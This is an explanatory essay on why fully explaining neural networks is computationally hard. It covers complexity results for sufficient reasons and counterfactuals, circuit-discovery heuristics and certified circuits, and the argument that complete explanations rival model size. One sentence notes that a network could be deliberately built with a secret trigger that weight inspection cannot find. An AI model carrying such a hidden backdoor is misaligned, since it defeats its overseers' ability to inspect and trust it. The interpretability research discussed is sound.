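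In a decision tree, one can find the nearest counterfactual by working back from the leaves and noting at each branching point the smallest number of features that would have to change to reach the opposite decision. No similar shortcut finds the smallest sufficient reason, even though one can read a decision off the tree in seconds.

Networks are harder because they can encode arbitrary logical formulas. Suppose each condition in a list offers three alternatives, such as "a or b or not c". Deciding whether some setting of the variables meets every condition is 3-SAT, an NP-complete case of satisfiability. A network can represent the list with one hidden neuron per condition. For the example, the neuron is relu(c − a − b), which is 1 when the condition fails and 0 otherwise. The output neuron computes 1 minus the sum of the hidden neurons, so it is 1 only when no condition fails.

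If the network outputs 1 on an arbitrarily chosen input, that input meets all the conditions. If it outputs 0, the remaining question is whether the empty set of features is a sufficient reason for that output, meaning that the network outputs 0 on every input. This is true exactly when no input meets all the conditions. A fast way to check sufficient reasons would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

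This network has one hidden layer. The hardness proofs of Barceló and colleagues hold for a small, fixed number of layers, and Adolfi and colleagues later used their techniques for circuits to tighten some results on input queries. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) cite both, among others, as showing that finding a smallest sufficient reason is hard even with one hidden layer.

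Depth still makes some difference in a finer analysis. Barceló and colleagues show that, when the number of changes is the parameter, the counterfactual query is strictly easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36. The result applies to networks whose weights have few digits, and it assumes that a certain hierarchy of parameterized complexity classes does not collapse.

Although a smallest sufficient reason explains only a single decision, finding one is in the same complexity class as finding a global sufficient circuit, because the reason must hold for every setting of the remaining features.

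### Checking a claim over a region

Checking a sufficient reason is a case of verification, which means proving that a network has some property on every input in a region. A single input with a forbidden output refutes the property. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, prove that deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks with real-valued inputs, where linear inequalities describe the region and the forbidden outputs. Deciding whether the property holds is therefore co-NP-complete.

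With real numbers, it isn't obvious that short evidence exists, because an offending input might need a very long string of digits. An earlier proof by Katz and colleagues overlooked this. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLU neurons are active as the evidence. Given the list, every neuron computes a linear function, and linear programming, a standard polynomial-time method, either finds an offending input that matches the list or shows that there is none. The hard part is finding the right list, because a network with 50 ReLU neurons has up to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible lists.

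A hardness proof can again encode 3-SAT, but it must also force each real-valued input to be 0 or 1. Two neurons can do this, because relu(x − ½) + relu(½ − x) equals ½ only at those two values. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It also stays NP-hard when the weights and biases are limited to zero, one positive number and one negative number.

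### Settling for a near-best explanation

A user might accept a sufficient reason that is larger than the smallest one. According to a theorem in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025), it is still Σ₂-hard to find one whose size is within a factor of just under √n of the smallest, where n is the number of input features. For 10,000 features, that factor is nearly 100. The theorem applies to robust sufficient reasons, which let the other features vary only within a limited range.

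For counterfactuals, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, prove a result with a far larger factor. They use a common formulation in which a method looks for the change that minimises

(output − requested output)² + λ × cost of the change,

where λ sets how much the cost matters. Let p be any polynomial. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a score within a factor of 2ᵖ⁽ⁿ⁾ of the best one for ReLU networks with n neurons and one hidden layer. The same holds for sums of decision trees and for nearest-neighbour models, which classify an input by comparing it with stored examples.

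Artelt and colleagues also start from 3-SAT, and a variant of the network above shows where such a factor can come from. Suppose the network outputs a huge number M times the number of failed conditions, and the requested output is 0. If some setting meets all the conditions, the best score is λ times the cost of reaching it. Any setting that fails a condition scores at least M². M can be exponentially large because even then it takes relatively few digits to write down. A method with the guarantee would therefore have to find a setting that meets every condition, if one exists.

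In this example, the exponential factor measures how badly a method can miss the requested output, and has little to do with how much larger than necessary its change to the input is. Artelt and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Weng and colleagues on the size of the change. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can always find a change that alters a ReLU network's decision and is at most roughly ln n times as large as the smallest such change, where n is the number of neurons. For a million neurons, the factor is about 14.

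The 2026 theorems cover binary inputs, and the question remains open for continuous ones. Artelt and colleagues also observe that heuristic methods often produce useful counterfactuals, with no guarantee that these are close to the best, and they recommend more study of average cases.

### Explaining all decisions at once

A global sufficient reason is a set of features that is a sufficient reason for every input, so the features outside it never affect a decision. For the lender's model, the set consists of all three features. If the model also received the applicant's shoe size but its decisions did not depend on it, the set could leave shoe size out.

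Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) prove in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that a network always has exactly one minimal global sufficient reason, which contains every feature that matters for at least one input. But a single decision can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons. This difference affects how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient reason.

| Model | Smallest sufficient reason for one decision | Smallest for all decisions |
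|---|---|---|
| Linear models | P | co-NP-complete |
| Decision trees | NP-complete | P |
| Networks | Σ₂-complete | co-NP-complete |

For networks, the global query is easier than the local one, the reverse of the pattern for sufficient circuits. One can answer the global query by solving one verification problem per feature, whereas the local query may require solving exponentially many.

For linear models, by contrast, it can be hard to tell whether a feature ever affects the output. Suppose one feature has weight 1, the others have whole-number weights, and the model outputs "yes" when the sum reaches 1,000. The first feature matters only if some combination of the others adds up to exactly 999. Deciding whether such a combination exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

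The minimal global set is often uninformative, because nearly every feature matters for some input. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, therefore study a weaker condition, based on how often two random applicants who match on the features in a set get the same decision. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the lender's model gives them the same decision 81% of the time when they match on whether they have a job, and 87.5% when they also match on the guarantor. Adding a feature to the set never lowers this average.

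Fixing one more of an applicant's features can make the decision less certain. The applicant with a job and savings but no guarantor got a loan. Among people with a job, 75% get a loan, but among those with a job and no guarantor, only 50% do.

Adding a feature to the set never lowers the global average, so we can remove features one at a time until any further removal would bring the average below the required level. No group of the remaining features can then be removed either. When the average is taken over a fixed dataset, this procedure takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks. The corresponding local problem is still NP-hard. The procedure's guarantee covers only the dataset, but a full explanation has to cover every input.

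Another kind of global explanation is a rule such as "anyone with a job and savings gets a loan". Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2026), in *Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity*, show that checking whether such a rule is correct is easy for linear models and co-NP-complete for networks. Checking that no more general rule would also be correct is Π₂-complete for networks. Their rules can also state that two features are equal or different, as in "has a job, and has savings exactly when there is no guarantor". Checking whether these rules are correct is co-NP-complete even for decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can merge.

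### When simple models are combined

Many systems combine the votes of several models. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) show in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that when these models are all decision trees or all linear models, the four queries in Barceló and colleagues' table fall into the same complexity classes as for networks, even if each model has a fixed, small size.

The difficulty depends on how many models vote and what kind they are. A small number of decision trees remains tractable, but two linear models are already hard. One reason is that the first model can vote "yes" only when a weighted sum is at least 1,000, and the second only when the same sum is at most 1,000. Finding an input that gets both votes then means making the sum exactly 1,000, which is the subset-sum problem again.

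Explanations can be easier to compute for additive models, which apply a separate function to each feature and add up the results. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that the difficulty depends on the type of input. If each feature has a fixed number of possible values, one can try them all to find the feature's best and worst contributions, then rank the features as in a linear model, so counterfactuals and smallest sufficient reasons can be found in polynomial time. Deciding whether a feature is redundant for every input is still co-NP-complete. With continuous inputs and a small neural network for each feature, the counterfactual problem is NP-complete and the sufficient-reason problem is co-NP-hard.

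The additive structure still saves a lot of work in that last case. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues first bound how far each feature could push the total towards the opposite decision, which requires verifying only the small one-feature networks. They then rank the features by these bounds and use binary search to find how many to keep. For 1,000 features, this takes about ten checks of the whole model, whereas a general network might need exponentially many. However, developers have to choose this architecture before training, so the method cannot explain an existing network whose features interact.

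### Proving that something simpler would do

People often suspect that a model is more complicated than its behaviour requires, for example that it could make all the same decisions with fewer inputs. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) shows that checking that a single input is unnecessary is co-NP-complete if a compact circuit computes the system's scores and every combination of binary inputs can occur.

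Choosing which inputs to keep becomes harder when some combinations never occur. If two sensors always agree, either can be dropped but not both, so there is no longer a unique smallest set. Deciding whether there is a set of at most a given number of inputs that preserves every decision is then Σ₂-complete.

Simas illustrates the gap between testing and proof with a classifier of handwritten digits that reads sixteen image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks are enough to reproduce every prediction on 510 held-out inputs, but it takes fifteen to do so on all 4¹⁶ (about four billion) possible inputs. For each of the four extra blocks, there is a pair of inputs that differ only in blocks outside the smaller set but get different predictions. Simas could establish the result for all possible inputs without running each one because the classifier is a decision tree, whose leaves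 can be compared directly. Such checks can take polynomial time for systems with a known structure of this kind.

Deciding whether a smaller network computes the same function is also hard. Given a 3-SAT formula, one can build a network that outputs 1 if its inputs satisfy the formula and exactly one of two extra inputs is 1, and outputs 0 otherwise. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the network always outputs 0, and an output neuron can do the same without hidden neurons. If some assignment does satisfy it, then under that assignment the network computes the XOR of the two extra inputs, which no linear model can compute. Deciding whether the hidden neurons are unnecessary is therefore co-NP-hard.

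The general question is whether there is a network below a given size that agrees with the original on every input, so it has the Σ₂ form. Someone may find a simpler model by insight or luck, but they still have to show that it is equivalent.

### What a full explanation would have to answer

Full reverse-engineering does not require an answer to every query in this section. Someone can know all the rules of chess without knowing the best move. Similarly, an account of how a network works does not have to list the nearest counterfactual or the smallest sufficient reason for each input.

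Correctness on every input is harder to give up. Checking that a proposed account agrees with a network on every input is a verification problem, and it is co-NP-hard even when the account is just "it always outputs 0". An account built from the weights can include its own proof, as the explanation of neurons A and B did. But unless NP equals co-NP, which most researchers doubt, some correct accounts of networks have no short proof.

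Translating networks into a simpler kind of model does not avoid the problem. Counterfactuals are easy to find for decision trees, so a fast method for turning any network into an equivalent tree would make them easy to find for networks too, which would imply that P equals NP. Some networks also have no small equivalent tree. For example, a tree that outputs 1 exactly when an odd number of its 100 binary inputs are 1 needs 2¹⁰⁰ leaves.

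Yet anyone can understand that rule, and whoever knows it can answer the queries at once, because changing any one input alters the decision and the only sufficient reason is the whole input. People can also follow a small decision tree easily, although finding smallest sufficient reasons for decision trees in general is NP-complete. Hardness across a class of models is therefore weak evidence that people cannot understand a particular model in that class. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that complexity is the right measure of interpretability, and they note that their ranking of linear models and trees depends on the query.

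## What worst-case hardness says about trained networks

The hardness theorems cover every possible network, including many that nobody would train. The guest-list network is one of these, since Adolfi and colleagues chose its weights by hand to encode a puzzle. The complexity argument is about networks that developers train on text or images, so it also depends on the claim that searching these networks is as hard as searching the worst ones, which no theorem establishes.

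### Hard problems with easy cases

Satisfiability is the best-known reason to doubt that worst-case hardness predicts difficulty in practice. It was the first problem proved NP-complete, yet engineers solve large cases of it every day. They check chip designs and software by translating them into logical formulas, and programs called SAT solvers often solve formulas with more than a million variables. These formulas have a structure in which fixing one variable usually forces the values of many others, so a solver can rule out huge numbers of settings at once. The same solvers can fail on random formulas with fewer than a thousand variables.

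Trained networks may be more like chip designs than random formulas. Training sets the weights through many small improvements on real data, and it isn't obvious why this would hide a hard puzzle in them.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have internal structure that makes circuits easy to find. General-purpose heuristics, which often work but come with no guarantee, might then do well. But they judge that the evidence so far is against this. The circuits that researchers have found with heuristics often do not match the network, contain unnecessary components, or change with the task and the method's settings. They also defend worst-case analysis because so little is known about trained networks, and this analysis identifies the queries that someone can answer without assuming anything about those networks.

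A heuristic's failure is not strong evidence that good circuits are hard to find in trained networks. It may return a poor circuit for that reason, but also because the heuristic is bad or the network has no small circuit for that behaviour. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the best circuit, which researchers can establish only in very small networks. The optimists have no strong evidence either. Nobody has identified a property shared by trained networks that makes circuit searches provably fast. Adolfi and colleagues want researchers to look for one, because an algorithm could exploit it and still come with a guarantee.

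### What NP-hardness leaves open

A problem can be NP-hard and still be easy in nearly every case that comes up. Suppose a host wants to seat a hundred guests at three large tables so that no two acquaintances share a table. This problem is NP-complete. But if each pair of guests has an even chance of knowing each other, there will be about 61,000 groups of four mutual acquaintances on average. Any one of these groups makes the seating impossible, so the answer is almost always "no", and a computer can confirm this almost at once by finding one such group.

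To show that circuit queries are hard for typical trained networks, someone would have to describe what those networks are like and prove hardness for them. Nobody has done so. Even a proof that P and NP differ would not be enough, because every problem in NP could still be easy on average. Cryptography relies on problems that are hard on average, and the usual assumptions about them imply that someone could deliberately build a network with a secret trigger that no efficient inspection of its weights would find.

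Exhaustive search is also possible when the part searched is small. Thirty neurons have about a billion subsets, and at a thousand runs per second a computer could try them all in twelve days. Fifty neurons would take more than 35,000 years. Researchers who want to use this method on a large model must first choose which thirty neurons to search, with no guarantee that they have chosen the right ones.

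Finally, a circuit can be useful without a guarantee that it is the smallest possible. If a heuristic finds a circuit of forty neurons for one prompt, anyone can run the circuit on that prompt and check whether it gives the network's output. They may never learn whether thirty neurons would have been enough, but that matters little to someone who wants to understand how the network handled the prompt.

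### The standing of the assumptions

The theorems depend mainly on the assumptions that P differs from NP and that some problems in W[1] are not fixed-parameter tractable. Nobody has proved or refuted either. The second is stronger, because if P equalled NP, every problem in W[1] would be fixed-parameter tractable.

A fast algorithm for any of the thousands of NP-complete problems would disprove the assumption that P and NP differ, but nobody has found one.

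### Quasi-minimal circuits and binary search

Finding the smallest circuit is intractable in general, so Adolfi and colleagues propose looking for a quasi-minimal one instead. This circuit has at least one known component whose removal breaks it, but it may also contain components it doesn't need. For a single input, a binary search finds such a circuit quickly.

If a network's components are removed one at a time, in any order, the output is right at the start and wrong once all of them are gone. At some point, then, removing one more component must break a working circuit. A binary search can find such a point. It first removes the first half of the components and runs what is left. If the circuit still works, the search continues among the remaining components, and if it fails, the search removes only the first quarter instead. Each test halves the range, so a network with a million neurons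 takes about twenty tests.

The six-component network of Hadad and colleagues shows what this search can and cannot find. The network outputs 1 when an odd number of its components are 1. Component v₁ is x₂, v₂ and v₃ are x₁, v₄ and v₅ are 1 if the inputs differ, and v₆ is always 0. Removing the components in order from v₆ downwards gives these results.

| Components left | Output | Same as the network? |
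|---|---|---|
| v₁ to v₆ | x₂ | Yes |
| v₁ to v₅ | x₂ | Yes |
| v₁ to v₄ | x₁ | No |
| v₁ to v₃ | x₂ | Yes |
| v₁ and v₂ | 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ | No |
| v₁ | x₂ | Yes |
| None | 0 | No |

The search first tests v₁ to v₃, which work, and then v₁ and v₂, which do not. It stops there without testing v₁ alone and returns v₁, v₂ and v₃, with v₃ as the component whose removal breaks the circuit.

In the opposite order, the search starts by removing v₁, v₂ and v₃. This fails because the rest always output 0. Removing only v₁ fails too, so the search returns the whole network. That is a correct answer to the query, since removing v₁ breaks the network, but it explains nothing. Adolfi and colleagues note that the search can be steered towards smaller circuits, for instance by using weights and gradients to estimate how much each component matters. This makes a good result more likely but doesn't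 guarantee it.

### Four grades of minimality

Hadad and colleagues place quasi-minimal circuits at the bottom of a scale with four grades.

| Grade | Condition on a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing a certain component breaks it | v₁ to v₆ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁ to v₅ |
| Minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂ and v₄ |
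| Minimum | No faithful circuit is smaller | v₁ |

The paper gives v₁ to v₅ as its example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, but this circuit is also locally minimal. Removing v₁ makes the output always 0, and removing any one of the other four makes it wrong for some inputs. The whole network is a clearer example of the lowest grade, because v₆ is unnecessary.

The usual search for a small circuit is greedy. It starts with the whole network, tries removing each component in turn, and leaves a component out if the circuit still works without it. In this network it can remove only v₆, whatever order it follows, so it ends with five components when one would be enough. The binary search has a weaker guarantee but happened to find a circuit of three.

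The greedy search gets stuck because adding a component can make a faithful circuit unfaithful. Component v₁ is faithful alone, but v₁ and v₂ together are not. If adding components never made a faithful circuit unfaithful, a single greedy pass would always end at a minimal circuit. To see why, suppose the final circuit contained a smaller faithful circuit without some component c. When the search tested c, everything in that smaller circuit was still present, so the circuit would have been faithful without c and the search would have removed it.

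Hadad and colleagues obtain this property by using a stricter standard of faithfulness. The circuit must match the network whatever values the left-out components take, within the range they reach on a chosen set of inputs. Adding a component to the circuit then only removes a possible source of interference. The proof assumes that the left-out components can take these values in any combination.

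Under this stricter standard, any one of v₁ to v₅ in the toy network can flip the output if it is left out and may be either 0 or 1. The minimum circuit now has five components, so the greedy search does find it. This is partly because the standard allows for situations that never arise, such as v₂ and v₃ having different values. In the network itself, they are equal on every input.

A minimal circuit can still be larger than the minimum. To measure the gap, Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets, sets of components whose removal breaks the whole network. Under the stricter standard, every faithful circuit must include at least one member of each blocking set, and the smallest collection of components that does so is the minimum circuit. Finding that collection is again NP-complete, but solvers often do it quickly. Using only blocking sets of up to three components gives a lower bound on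 the size of any faithful circuit.

They tried this on a network of about thirty neurons that classifies handwritten digits. It has billions of possible circuits but only a few thousand sets of up to three neurons. In some runs the greedy circuit was exactly as large as the lower bound, which proves that no smaller one exists. Finding a minimum circuit was therefore feasible in these runs, though the trained network was tiny.

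### Why discovered circuits are often unfaithful

Much of the work on finding circuits automatically relies on greedy removal. A well-known algorithm that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023 goes through the components one at a time and removes each one if doing so changes the model's behaviour only a little. The table compares how much computation such methods need for a network with a million components.

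| Method | Tests needed | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | About 20 | A quasi-minimal circuit |
| One greedy pass | 1 million | A faithful circuit, with a quasi-minimal one along the way |
| Repeated greedy passes | Up to 500 billion | A locally minimal circuit |
| Trying every subset | About 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ | The minimum circuit |

The third method runs in polynomial time, but at a thousand tests per second it could take sixteen years. So for large models, a query can take too long to be practical even when it counts as tractable in complexity theory.

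Adolfi and colleagues use this to explain why greedy methods find interesting circuits and why those circuits are still disappointing. The algorithm of Conmy and colleagues runs in polynomial time, so it can't solve the hard queries in general unless P equals NP. But it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which share some of the uses of better ones. They reproduce the behaviour on the inputs tested and contain a component that matters for it.

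The same account predicts the defects that researchers observe. Greedy methods test a circuit on chosen inputs, so it may fail on others. The circuit may also include superfluous components. Results vary too. In the toy network, the order of removal alone determined whether the binary search returned three components or six. Practical methods also tolerate a slight change in the output from each removal, and these changes can add up to a large one.

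Stricter criteria do not always help. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* reports that a circuit can pass the formal tests of faithfulness, completeness and minimality that Wang and colleagues proposed for language models, yet contain or coexist with a smaller circuit that also passes them. Removing components from some circuits that fail the completeness test even makes them pass it.

### What a guarantee costs

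Hadad and colleagues measured how often circuits found by ordinary testing fail on nearby images, and what it takes to prevent this. They ran two versions of a greedy pass on small vision networks. The sampled version checked each removal on three images from one class. The certified version used the verifier to check each removal on all images close to those three. The verifier then checked the sampled circuits over the same region, and those that passed count as robust in the table. The components were neurons in the digit network (MNIST) and filters in the others. A filter is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern at different places in an image.

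| Images | Sampled: time | Size | Robust | Certified: time | Size | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.31 s | 12.6 | 19.2% | 612 s | 15.8 | 100% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 0.23 s | 16.5 | 46.5% | 2,971 s | 19.2 | 100% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.11 s | 28.9 | 27.6% | 991 s | 29.6 | 100% |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 0.01 s | 5.8 | 9.5% | 180 s | 6.8 | 100% |

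The certified circuits were only slightly larger than the sampled ones, so the networks contained small circuits that held up throughout the region. The sampled search missed them because it never tested whether circuits held up throughout the region. For networks of this size, then, hardness slowed the search for robust circuits but did not prevent researchers from finding them. The certified search took about 2,000 times as long as the sampled search on MNIST and about 13,000 times as long on CIFAR-10.

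The circuits' small sizes also depend on the region being small. When Hadad and colleagues allowed changes five times as large to each pixel of the digits, none of the sampled circuits was robust, and the certified ones grew to an average of 28.8 neurons, which is most of the network. A full explanation has to cover every input, and this result suggests that a circuit that does so might leave out very little of the network. The digit network may be a poor guide, though, because a network with so few neurons has few it can do without.

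Size is the main obstacle to using the method on current models. A greedy pass needs one proof per component, and on MNIST each took just under 20 seconds on average. At that rate, a million components would take more than half a year, and proofs become harder as networks grow. Hadad and colleagues report that the best verifiers handle networks with millions of weights, but that transformers remain a major challenge. Large language models have thousands of times that many weights, or more.

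### When many circuits fit

A network could be easy to search because it is redundant. If a thousand different circuits produce a behaviour, a heuristic is more likely to find one. But these circuits are rival explanations, and finding one does not show which of them describes how the network works.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined how common this is by searching tiny networks exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and ran every possible circuit on its own. A circuit was a choice of neurons and connections, so two circuits could differ in a single connection.

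They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on the test data. They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning a logical operation, such as AND or OR, to each neuron. Each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500 across all the circuits.

Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and looked for a place in the network that carries it out. They tested two algorithms for computing XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. The other checks for "the first but not the second" and for "the second but not the first", and accepts either. They changed the values of the neurons that supposedly held an intermediate result and checked whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements.

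The number of circuit interpretations grew rapidly with network size. The median was 38 for networks with two neurons in each hidden layer. With five, it was 910,000, which is an undercount because the search left out the densest circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation. The counts fell when a network had to learn several logical operations at once, but the decline levelled off after about four operations.

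It is uncertain how far this extends to large models, which have to fit far more data and may have less freedom. Méloux and colleagues took one step toward such models with a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers exhaustively, and found 3,209 circuits there that reproduced the output of those layers. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

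In these experiments, choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic response of accepting any explanation that lets people predict and control the network, but this would not be enough for full reverse-engineering. They also point to stricter standards, which would require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and justify leaving any component out. An explanation of the XOR network that met such a standard would be longer and would have to describe the redundancy instead of picking one of the 85 circuits.

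### Heuristics for language models

Researchers who work on language models mostly use methods that have no guarantees. Some search a replacement network, which imitates the model but is easier to read, and others look for faster heuristics that work on the model itself.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced a faster heuristic called CircuitLasso. It records components' activations on many inputs instead of removing components, then predicts each component's activation as a weighted sum of the activations of earlier ones. A penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, and the connections with nonzero weights form the circuit.

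Yin and colleagues tested the method on 17 small transformers with known circuits. Its answers differed from the true circuit by 3.2 connections on average, compared with 3.0 for the most accurate established method they ran, and it took 16 seconds per case instead of 49. Most of its errors were missed connections. This is better evidence than a test on a model whose circuits nobody knows, but the benchmark's designers gave each transformer a clear circuit, so these transformers may be easier to search than ordinary ones.

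The largest model in the study, Gemma-2-9B, has nine billion parameters. The task was to predict people's professions from their biographies, using training data in which profession and gender were closely linked. Yin and colleagues ranked the features in one layer by how much they contributed to the prediction, selected the gender-related ones by hand, and switched them off. On data without the link, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 81.5%, and to 96.9% after they retrained the final classifier. The computation took under two minutes, compared with about fifteen for a method based on interventions.

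So a heuristic can find something useful in a model far beyond the reach of certified search. The heuristic found a list of relevant features in a single layer, which is much less than a circuit through the whole model. Yin and colleagues traced circuits across several layers only in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and they say their method lacks the guarantees of methods that optimise faithfulness directly.

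One of the GPT-2 circuits contains a connection from a feature for hunger and thirst to a feature for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues regard this as a spurious correlation, probably due to sentences in which both occur. A method that only observes activations cannot distinguish such a coincidence from a real influence. Switching off the first feature and watching the second would test this directly, but doing so for every connection would require the work that the method was meant to avoid.

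## The argument that a complete explanation is nearly as long as the model

The compression argument is about the length of the finished explanation, so it would hold even if circuits were easy to find. Theorems on this subject exist, but people usually make the argument informally, by giving an estimate and pointing out what else would follow if they were wrong.

### A manual of ten terabytes

The estimate comes from a comment by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt on *Sparsify* (2024), a research agenda by the interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey. *Sparsify* proposed using sparse autoencoders to describe whole networks as accurately and briefly as possible. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations in terms of a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. Greenblatt pointed out that even the shortest description might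 be enormous. For a model of 10 terabytes, he wrote, one should perhaps expect a complete manual of about 10 terabytes, as much text as 10 million copies of *Moby-Dick*. He added that using concepts people already have might make the manual 100 times shorter.

An English word takes up about six bytes, including the space after it, so 10 terabytes of text is about 1.7 trillion words. The table shows how long it would take to read this and some shorter texts at 250 words a minute, day and night.

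| Text | Size | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Manual as long as the model | 10 TB | 12,700 years |
| Manual 100 times shorter | 100 GB | 127 years |
| English Wikipedia, at about 5 billion words | 30 GB | 38 years |
| The weights of a small digit classifier with 100,000 weights | 200 kB | 2 hours |

The first figure may be too low. English prose carries about one bit of information per character, while a byte can hold eight. If the model's 10 terabytes contained no redundancy, the same information would take up about 80 terabytes in English.

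Greenblatt saw no clear reason why succinct explanations that capture most of a model's performance could not exist, but he saw several reasons to think that producing them is very hard. He gave ambitious interpretability about a 5% chance of full success before AI massively speeds up the research.

### From a short explanation to a small model

Greenblatt's comment mentions "good a priori reasons" for the estimate but doesn't state them. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) offer one in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They write that researchers want a description of a huge model that is highly detailed but also short enough for a person to work with. The weights of today's advanced models take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what such a model does, the model might be made orders of magnitude more efficient, and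 such a complex system might never have been necessary.

In more detail, the argument is that a complete explanation contains everything needed to work out the model's outputs, so a programmer could turn it into a program of about the same length. If the explanation were much shorter than the model, this program would be a much smaller model that performed just as well. Developers have good reason to look for such a program, because large models are expensive to run, but they have not found one. A complete explanation that short therefore probably does not exist.

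Hendrycks and Hiscott quote a similar remark that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made in a 2018 interview. He said that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, the task would have been "a solved problem ages ago".

The reasoning also applies to explanations much longer than a paragraph. A 10-terabyte model is ten billion times as long as a one-kilobyte paragraph. Someone could read 100 megabytes in about seven months of full-time work, but an explanation of that length would still imply a model 100,000 times smaller than the original.

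The argument's weak point is its assumption that developers would have found a smaller program if one existed. Another commenter on *Sparsify* shares Greenblatt's intuition about length, but expects that the shortest program that performs as well as a given network is much more efficient and looks nothing like a network. Developers train networks because searching through all possible programs is intractable. A short program may also be too slow to use. For example, a program that plays perfect chess by working through every possible continuation is only a few pages long, but no computer could run it long enough to choose a first move.

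Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that a shorter explanation covering only the main patterns would miss the long tail of unusual cases, which accounts for much of a model's complexity and is where risks often arise. A sceptic in the 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* makes a similar point, roughly estimating that an explanation that captures less than 98% of GPT-4's performance may cover only what the weaker GPT-3.5 could already do.

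Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, express this trade-off in bits:

length of the full description = length of the explanation + length of the corrections.

The corrections are what must be added to the explanation to recover the model's actual behaviour. For the past tense of English verbs, the explanation could be "add -ed", and the corrections would be a list of about 200 irregular verbs. The rule replaces thousands of separate entries, so the rule and the list together are short. The compression argument claims that most of a large model's behaviour is like the irregular verbs and follows no short rule, so shortening the explanation only lengthens the list of corrections.

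### How much of the file an explanation must carry

The first premise of the argument is that a complete explanation must contain all the information in the model. It can omit details of the weight file that don't affect the outputs, such as the order of the neurons in a layer, but this saves very little. Specifying the order of 4,096 neurons takes about 43,000 bits, while the weights that connect them to a previous layer of the same size take up 268 million bits at 16 bits each. The explanation can also omit the scale of each ReLU neuron, because doubling the weights and bias going in and halving the weights going out doesn't change what the network computes. But that saves only one number per neuron, and each neuron in such a layer has thousands of weights.

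Larger savings have to come from leaving out parts of the weights that hardly affect the output, and researchers can measure how much of a trained network these parts make up. Leaving them out still changes the outputs slightly, so the resulting explanation is not completely faithful. Requiring complete faithfulness helps the argument, because every digit with any effect then counts. But it is more than most people want from an explanation, since someone who asks how a model translates French does not need to know its outputs to the ninth decimal place.

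The second premise is that the information in a large trained network takes up nearly as much space as its weights. Lillicrap and Kording support it with the example of balloons. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. None of these facts follows from the others, so a system that can reproduce them all has to store each one. A language model learns an enormous number of such facts from its training text.

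But not every network gets its information from the world. Some programs learn to play Go only by playing against themselves, starting from the rules. In principle, rerunning such a program's training code with the same random numbers would recreate its weights exactly, and a computer can generate those numbers from a single starting value. The code and that value therefore completely describe the network, and they stay short even if it has billions of weights. For these networks, the second premise is false if it refers to Kolmogorov complexity.

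The training code does not explain why the program prefers one move to another, so it is little help to anyone who wants to understand the network. The argument therefore has to be about the shortest description that people can use, rather than the shortest of any kind. The theory of Kolmogorov complexity gives no lower limit on the length of a usable description, except that it can't be shorter than the shortest description overall.

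Sharkey questions whether an explanation should be compared with the weights. He thinks researchers want to understand what a network does on a dataset, including which features are active and which computations take place on each input. A record of all this would be far longer than the weights. A description that reuses the same parts for many inputs could be much shorter than this record but still longer than the network. For the same reason, he rejects the suggestion that training a smaller model could give a shorter description. If the smaller model performs equally well, he expects it to pack more computations into fewer neurons, which would leave just as much to describe.

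The commenter who made this suggestion asked how to measure the length of such a description, and Sharkey answered that he had no formal definition. Other researchers have since proposed using the length of a proof about the network's behaviour.

### Concepts the reader already has

"This network answers yes when the picture shows a pedestrian" is a short explanation that is useful to anyone who can recognise a pedestrian. A programmer cannot turn it into a short program, because the program would also have to recognise pedestrians, and Hinton says there are no simple rules for doing that. An explanation can therefore be much shorter than any equally good model if it relies on what the reader already knows. Gauderis and colleagues argue more generally that the complexity of an explanation depends on the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and computational abilities.

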